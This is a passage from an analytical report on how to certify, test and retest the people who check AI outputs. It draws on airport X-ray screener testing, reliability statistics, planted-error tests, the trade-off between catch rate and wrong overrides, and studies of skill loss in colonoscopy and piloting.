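Neither certificate requires a second examination. AAIA holders renew every three years through education credits, according to *Certification*, an entry in the American occupational database O*NET OnLine. ISACA's *How to get AAIA certified* puts the requirement at ten hours of education a year. ISACA doesn't allow holders to resit the examination while they are certified. Someone who passed in 2025 could therefore still hold the certificate in 2035 without having been tested on the AI systems in use by then.

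These arrangements are reasonable for the people the certificates are meant for, who mostly write policies or audit systems. They do what Gaube and colleagues call systemic and compliance oversight, and a written exam can show whether they know the law. But a hospital or benefits office could mistake the same certificate for evidence that someone can check individual outputs.

BABL AI's *EU AI Act QMS Oversight Certification Handbook* (2024) describes four courses, on the AI Act's requirements, risk assessment, governance and the statistics of AI testing, followed by an examination. Those who pass become a "Certified AI Quality Manager" (QMS stands for quality management system). The statistics course could help someone work out how often a fraud detector is wrong, but a caseworker reviewing a flagged claim needs to know whether the detector is wrong about that claim.

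### What accreditation would add

ANAB, an American accreditation board, has accredited four of the IAPP's privacy certificates under the 2012 edition of ISO/IEC 17024, the standard for bodies that certify people. IAPP's *ANAB Accreditation* does not list the AIGP, although IAPP (2025) says in its candidate handbook that the AIGP follows the same policies. The AAIA's position is slightly less clear, because its O*NET entry mentions accreditation by the American National Standards Institute. ISACA's own guide, which is probably the better source, lists only four of its other certificates as accredited.

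Accreditation wouldn't make either examination a test of performance. The IAPP's accredited privacy certificates also use multiple-choice questions. ISO's 2025 draft defines competence as the ability to apply knowledge and skills to achieve intended results, and requires evidence that an assessment measures what it is supposed to measure. A written exam can meet that requirement if the certifier claims only to test knowledge of AI governance, but it would be much harder to defend if the certifier claimed that certificate holders could catch AI errors.

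The new edition (ISO, 2026) adds requirements for certifiers that use AI. The draft's requirements included human oversight of the AI and staff competent to provide it. The IAPP's remote examinations already use face recognition to compare candidates with their identity documents, and a person checks when the software can't confirm a match. Certifiers have until 27 March 2029 to move to the new edition, according to IAS (2026), another accreditation body. They may then have to show an accreditor that their own overseers are competent, and they have no standard test for that either.

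### How airports test X-ray screeners

Airport screeners have much the same problem as people who oversee a reliable AI system, because almost every bag is harmless and they have to notice the rare one that isn't. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1998* (2015), which is still in force, governs their training and certification in the EU. The rules have long required screeners to pass a standardised test of reading X-ray images before they start work and again at least every three years.

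Many airports also test screeners while they work, using a method called threat image projection. Software adds a stored image of a gun, knife, bomb or other prohibited item to the X-rays of between 1% and 4% of passengers' bags. A screener who suspects something presses a button, and the system immediately shows whether the item was projected. If it was, the screener checks the X-ray again without it. If it wasn't, staff inspect the bag. The screener's score is the percentage of projected items they spot.

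EU rules require extra training for screeners who score below a threshold, and these screeners must often recertify before they resume screening. Some airports reward or penalise staff according to their scores.

The method measures performance and also counteracts the "prevalence effect", people's tendency to miss things that seldom appear. A screener who finds several fictional knives a day has more reason to keep looking than one who has not seen a real knife in months.

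### What 1.2 million fictional threats showed

Airports used threat image projection for many years with little evidence that the scores meant anything. *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues) analysed about 1.2 million projected threats that 728 screeners at one European airport saw between 2015 and 2019. It examined how many projected threats each screener had to see before the score reflected skill more than luck, and whether the score predicted how well screeners found real items.

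To answer the first question, they estimated the scores' reliability, the share of the differences between screeners' scores that comes from real differences between the screeners. They split each person's responses at random into two halves and checked how closely the two scores agreed. More responses make a score more reliable, and a standard formula predicts by how much. If a test has reliability *r*, a test *k* times as long has reliability:

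*kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

In the first six months, 93 projected items per screener gave a reliability of 0.7. Under the Spearman-Brown formula, which fitted the airport's data well, twice as many items would give a reliability of 1.4 / 1.7, or about 0.82.

A reliability of 0.7 is enough to divide staff into stronger and weaker groups. Buser and colleagues recommend at least 0.8, and ideally over 0.9, before a score has consequences for an individual, such as compulsory retraining. Reaching 0.8 took 159 items per screener in the first six months but 324 in the last six months. By then screeners were spotting so many of the projected items that their scores bunched near the top. The data don't show whether they had become better at the job or had learned to recognise the images. In that later period, about four in five screeners saw too few items for a reliability of 0.8, and nobody saw enough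 for 0.9.

The airport also ran nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to carry prohibited items through security. Screeners found the item in 79% of them. Screeners whose projection scores were one standard deviation higher had nearly 50% higher odds of finding the item, so a screener one standard deviation above average would find about 85%. The projected items were easier to spot than the smuggled ones, so an airport shouldn't expect a screener who spots 90% of projected items to find 90% of smuggled ones.

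Detection depended more on how well an item was hidden than on who was looking. The odds of finding an item in the most difficult covert tests were about an eighth of those in the easiest, so a screener who found 90% of the easiest items might find only about half of the most difficult. Tests that use planted AI errors will have the same problem, so a vendor that chose the errors could produce almost any pass rate it wanted.

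These results are encouraging for testing AI overseers, but the screeners had no recommendation to follow. The airport's X-ray machines had no automatic explosive detection, so the screeners searched each image themselves. The method also measures only what screeners miss. The system didn't record false alarms in a usable form, so a screener could presumably have scored well by suspecting nearly everything. A variant that inserts complete stored images, some with a prohibited item and some without, can measure both misses and false alarms. For AI overseers, that would mean inserting old cases whose correct answers are known, some with an AI error and some without.

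Airports also have far more cases to work with. The average screener saw 345 projected items in six months, and since the airport projected items into 2.9% of bags, that means about 12,000 bags. The benefits-fraud overseer in the earlier example reviews at most 12 claims a day and would need about four years to review 12,000 claims.

### A checklist or an experiment?

Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, consider how an auditor could check that an organisation meets the AI Act's oversight rules. They describe two extremes. At one, the auditor works through a checklist, asking whether someone has told the overseer about automation bias, whether the overseer has had training on the system's limits and whether there is a stop button. At the other, researchers watch overseers at work for a set period and measure whether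 they notice bad outputs, intervene when necessary and override the outputs they should.

A checklist is cheap and familiar, but an organisation can tick every item while its overseers catch very few of the AI's errors. It is also hard to know when the list is complete, because an auditor could always add another item, such as the overseer's skills or the maximum length of a shift. An experiment gives direct evidence of how well overseers catch errors, but it needs people who can design and interpret one. Its result may not hold in another workplace, and Langer and colleagues leave open how often to repeat it after the system or the staff change.

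They suggest combining the two, for example by running an experiment when the checklist gives an unclear result. That seems the wrong trigger. In the knee MRI experiment, a checklist would have clearly favoured the clinicians, who still made more than a hundred errors by following the AI. It would make more sense to require an experiment wherever a missed error could kill or ruin someone, even if the checklist result is clear.

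Some kinds of oversight are hard to test by experiment because people disagree about the right answer. AI law is partly meant to ensure fairness, but fairness has several definitions that no system can satisfy at once. An examiner could plant a CV from which the software had dropped five years of experience, and every competent recruiter should catch the error. It is much less obvious how to score a recruiter who disagrees with the software about which of two similar candidates to interview. Langer and colleagues add that the skills overseers need vary with the job. Someone who monitors vehicles must stay alert for hours, while someone who reviews hiring or credit decisions may need training in moral reasoning.

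Without an agreed standard, they warn, almost any arrangement could pass as compliant, because an organisation can always argue afterwards that its arrangement was the best possible. Spain's suggested "forced error mode", which plants wrong outputs to test overseers, would at least produce a number that is harder to explain away.

### What a better reviewer is worth

Suppose an AI system makes 10,000 decisions and gets 2% of them wrong. That is 200 errors. A reviewer who catches 60% of them leaves 80, and one who catches 80% leaves 40. By that measure the second reviewer is twice as good. But suppose both also override 5% of the 9,800 correct outputs:

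| | No reviewer | Catches 60% of errors | Catches 80% of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI errors that remain | 200 | 80 | 40 |
| Correct outputs wrongly overridden | 0 | 490 | 490 |
| Wrong decisions in total | 200 | 570 | 530 |

Both reviewers now more than double the number of wrong decisions. The better reviewer prevents 160 errors, so their review reduces the total only if they wrongly override fewer than 160 of the 9,800 correct outputs, or about 1.6%. For the reviewer who catches 60% of errors, the limit is about 1.2%.

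The total counts all errors equally, but if a missed error does more than about three times as much harm as a wrong override, the better reviewer is worth having even at 5%. A missed brain bleed would easily pass that threshold. A wrongly stopped benefit might not do three times as much harm as a wrongly paid one, and might even do less.

Raising the catch rate from 60% to 80% prevents 40 wrong decisions, as does lowering the rate of wrong overrides from 5% to about 4.6%. This suggests that training should focus on avoiding wrong overrides. A certificate that reported only the catch rate would omit the rate that has the larger effect on the number of wrong decisions in this example.

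### How many errors a test needs

Suppose a regulator wants to be 95% confident that a candidate catches at least 90% of errors. Someone who catches exactly 90% has a 0.9ⁿ chance of catching *n* equally difficult errors in a row. That chance is 5.2% for 28 errors and 4.7% for 29, so the test needs at least 29 planted errors, and the candidate has to catch every one. If the candidate is allowed one miss, the test needs at least 46.

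At an error rate of 2%, about 1,450 cases would naturally contain 29 errors. The benefits-fraud overseer would need about 121 working days, or roughly six months, to review that many cases. Somebody else would still have to find out which of the software's outputs had been wrong.

The test would also fail many good people. A candidate who catches 95% of errors has only a 23% chance of catching 29 in a row. Allowing one miss in 46 raises the chance of passing to about 32%. The examiner can be fairly sure that those who pass are good but can't conclude much about those who fail, so taking away someone's livelihood for failing would be hard to justify.

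A standard of 90% may be unrealistic. In the knee experiment, clinicians reached the right diagnosis on about two-thirds of the scans the AI got wrong, so a typical participant would have had almost no chance of passing. A regulator would have to find out what good overseers can achieve before choosing a pass mark.

A shorter test can establish only a lower standard. The benefits office planned a yearly test of 40 old cases, of which the software had got 10 wrong. An overseer who catches all 10 has shown, with 95% confidence, a catch rate of at least 74%. If the overseer also accepts all 30 correct outputs, the true rate of wrong overrides could be as high as 9.5%, far above the level at which reviewing does more harm than good in the example. To show that this rate is below 1.6%, the overseer would have to accept about 180 correct outputs without a mistake. With 29 errors added, the test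 would have about 210 cases and take more than 17 hours at five minutes per case.

Measuring a whole team requires far fewer planted errors per person than measuring each overseer separately. If 20 overseers each face 10 planted errors and together catch 160 of the 200, the team's true catch rate is probably within about six percentage points of 80%. An employer or regulator can use that result to judge whether the oversight works, but not to decide which overseer to remove. In jobs with few cases, testing therefore supports the European model of employer responsibility better than it supports personal licences. ISO cautions in the new standard that certification isn't always justified and that other forms of qualification can suit a job better.

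### Why a test full of errors can flatter the candidate

An examiner can shorten the test by including errors in more of the cases. CASRA (2019), a Swiss research centre that makes tests for security screeners, puts a prohibited item in half of the images by default and calls this the "ideal relation for statistical purposes". At that rate, an examiner needs only 58 cases to include 29 errors, instead of 1,450.

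If half the cases in a test are wrong, the candidate soon notices and starts to check each one closely. At work, where one case in 50 is wrong, the same person has little reason to do so. People find a larger share of errors when errors are common (the prevalence effect), so the test score will be higher than the share of errors the candidate catches at work. Candidates who expect many errors will probably also reject more correct outputs.

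Passing a test like this doesn't show that a person will look for errors, but the test is still useful. It can identify people who lack the skill to recognise an error even when looking for one, which no amount of vigilance would make up for.

Planting errors in ordinary work comes closer to measuring that. If the benefits office planted a false flag or a missed fraud in 3% of an overseer's cases, the overseer would receive 29 planted errors in about four months. Collecting 100, roughly what the airport needed for a reliability of 0.7, would take more than a year. A radiologist or a moderator with hundreds of cases a day could reach 100 much sooner.

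Planting errors still changes the oversight being measured. If the software gets 2% of cases wrong and planted errors add another 3%, the overseer sees errors more than twice as often as before and probably pays more attention. The score therefore measures oversight with planting. An employer that stopped planting once everyone had passed could no longer rely on it, which is a good reason never to stop. The images of guns projected at airport screening are a safeguard as well as a test, and planted AI errors could be too.

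Planted errors bring their own risks. None may reach a patient or stop a real payment, so the system has to disclose that the output was planted as soon as the overseer responds, as airport systems do. A planted brain scan also takes a radiologist's attention away from a real one for a few minutes, which a hospital might accept on a quiet afternoon but not during a major accident. The employer also needs a steady supply of new errors, or overseers will learn to recognise the old ones. The airport replaced at least a tenth of its images every year, and even that may have been too few.

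Buser and colleagues warn that screeners who see threats only as projected images may assume a bag is safe once the system indicates that nothing was projected into it. Partly for this reason, the researchers want airports to keep running covert tests. An AI overseer who has just learned that a strange output was not planted might likewise relax when they should look again.

### Do overseers lose their skills?

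A test measures a person's skills on the day they take it. Bainbridge argued in 1983 that people lose the skills that automation takes over, and the World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox*, an opinion article from July 2026, applies the argument to AI. A lawyer who spends two years reviewing AI-drafted contracts may become worse at noticing what is missing from them, because that skill comes from drafting.

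The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues published a study of four Polish centres that had introduced AI to highlight possible growths on the screen. The doctors used it for some patients and worked without it for others. Budzyń and colleagues compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. The share in which the doctor found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648, a drop of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

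The drop is large enough to matter, because patients whose doctors find fewer adenomas are more likely to develop bowel cancer later. But the study was observational, so something else that changed at the same time may have contributed. Venet Osmani, who researches clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, pointed out that the number of colonoscopies nearly doubled after the AI arrived, from 795 to 1,382. Tired or hurried doctors would also find fewer adenomas. The patients in the later months may have had fewer to begin with.

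Another figure from the study supports this. In the later period, doctors using the AI found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, also below the 28.4% they had managed without it a few months earlier. Lost skill might explain part of that drop, but AI designed to find more adenomas should have made up for some of the loss. A busier clinic or a different mix of patients could lower the later detection rates both with and without AI. Three months is also a short time for a doctor who has done 2,000 examinations to lose the skill. The doctors may instead have got into the habit of waiting for the software to mark something, which might be easier to reverse than a loss of skill.

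In 2014 Stephen Casner and colleagues had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots could still scan the instruments and control the aircraft by hand reasonably well, even if they said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with mental tasks that were normally automated, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display, working out the next navigation step and recognising that an instrument had failed. Pilots whose minds wandered more during automated flight tended to do worse on these tasks.

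The study covered only sixteen pilots, and because nobody had tested them before they started using automation, it can't show how much skill each had lost. It does suggest that skills fade at different rates, and that the ones an overseer needs may be among the first to fade. Overseeing AI is much more like noticing that an instrument has failed than like holding an aircraft level.

### Practice without the AI

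If overseers lose the habit of judging cases for themselves, the natural remedy is to have them judge some without the AI. The World Economic Forum article recommends this and compares it to pilots regularly flying without the autopilot. Casner's results suggest that a radiologist should practise reaching a diagnosis, and a caseworker should practise deciding from the file whether a claim is honest.

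Practicing without AI on real cases can harm people if the AI is good. In the knee experiment, reading scans without AI led to about nine more wrong diagnoses per 100 scans. A hospital can avoid most of this harm by having the radiologist record a diagnosis first and then showing the AI's answer before the report goes out. The patient still benefits from the AI, and the hospital gets a running record of how accurate its radiologists are without it, which would reveal a decline like the one in Poland within months. This takes extra time, so most employers would probably do it for a sample of cases.

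The Berlin experiments with engineering students showed that being able to do the job unaided isn't enough. Overseers need practice without the AI to maintain their own judgement, and they also need practice with a faulty AI so that they keep using that judgement when they work with one.

### How recent is recent enough?

Most recency requirements count hours or events, such as a reactor operator's shifts or a pilot's landings. Hours are a poor measure for AI oversight, because someone who spends 500 hours with software that never fails has mostly practised agreeing with it. A better rule would also count the errors the overseer has dealt with, including planted ones. For example, an employer might require ten errors a quarter, including both false alarms and missed problems. Ten is a guess, because no study has established how many an overseer needs.

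The right interval between full tests is just as uncertain. If the Polish decline was a real loss of skill, a yearly test would be too infrequent. The pilots, however, seem to have kept their manual skills for years with little practice. An employer could estimate the right interval by giving the same kind of test to some overseers after three months, others after six and the rest after twelve, and then scheduling retests just before scores start to fall. The results would also help a certifier justify its renewal interval, as ISO's draft requires.

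An overseer who misses a retest deadline or does badly on the test should work under supervision until they have retrained and passed, as reactor operators and airport screeners already do in different forms. Because luck affects any single score so much, extra training is a sensible first response. Dismissal or loss of a licence should wait for more evidence, such as repeated low scores or a review of the overseer's real decisions.

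### Retesting when the model changes

Fixed retesting intervals don't suit software well, because an AI vendor can replace a model between two tests, or even two shifts. The reactor operators' requalification cycle and Germany's yearly test with simulated faults both use fixed intervals.

A new model's accuracy doesn't show whether overseers need retesting, so the vendor or the employer needs to run the old and new versions on the same past cases and compare the errors one by one. Suppose the two versions are equally accurate, and each gets 200 of the same 10,000 cases wrong. If 180 of those errors are the same, almost all of the overseers' experience still applies. If only 20 are the same, the overseers know how to catch 180 errors that no longer occur and have never seen the 180 that replaced them.

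If a new version of the AI makes few new errors, a written notice to overseers may be enough, and the employer can add those errors to the ones it plants as tests. If it makes many, overseers should practise on a sample of them and pass a short test before the version goes live. If the new version adds a task, such as reading a kind of scan the old one ignored, overseers may need to take a full examination.

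A major change in equipment does not always require retraining. Some airports have replaced flat X-ray images with three-dimensional ones that a screener can rotate. CASRA (2018) reports that screeners who had never seen such images transferred most of their skill to them without any training, though everyone took about four seconds longer per image. Sending every screener on a long course would have wasted much of the money, but airports still needed to allow for the extra time to avoid longer queues or hurried staff. Employers can use a short test on the new equipment to find out whether screeners need training or more time per image.

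The certificate has to allow for updates to the AI system. ISO's draft requires it to state any conditions and limits on its validity. The draft also requires the certifier to publish how it will check existing holders if a change in the scheme calls for further assessment. With some vendors, a certificate tied to one version of a model would expire every month, while one that covered "AI systems" in general would stay valid however much the product changed. A certificate could instead stay valid for a named product as long as the share of new errors in each update stayed below a stated limit, such as a quarter. The vendor would have to announce every update and provide the comparison with the previous version, and someone independent would have to check it.
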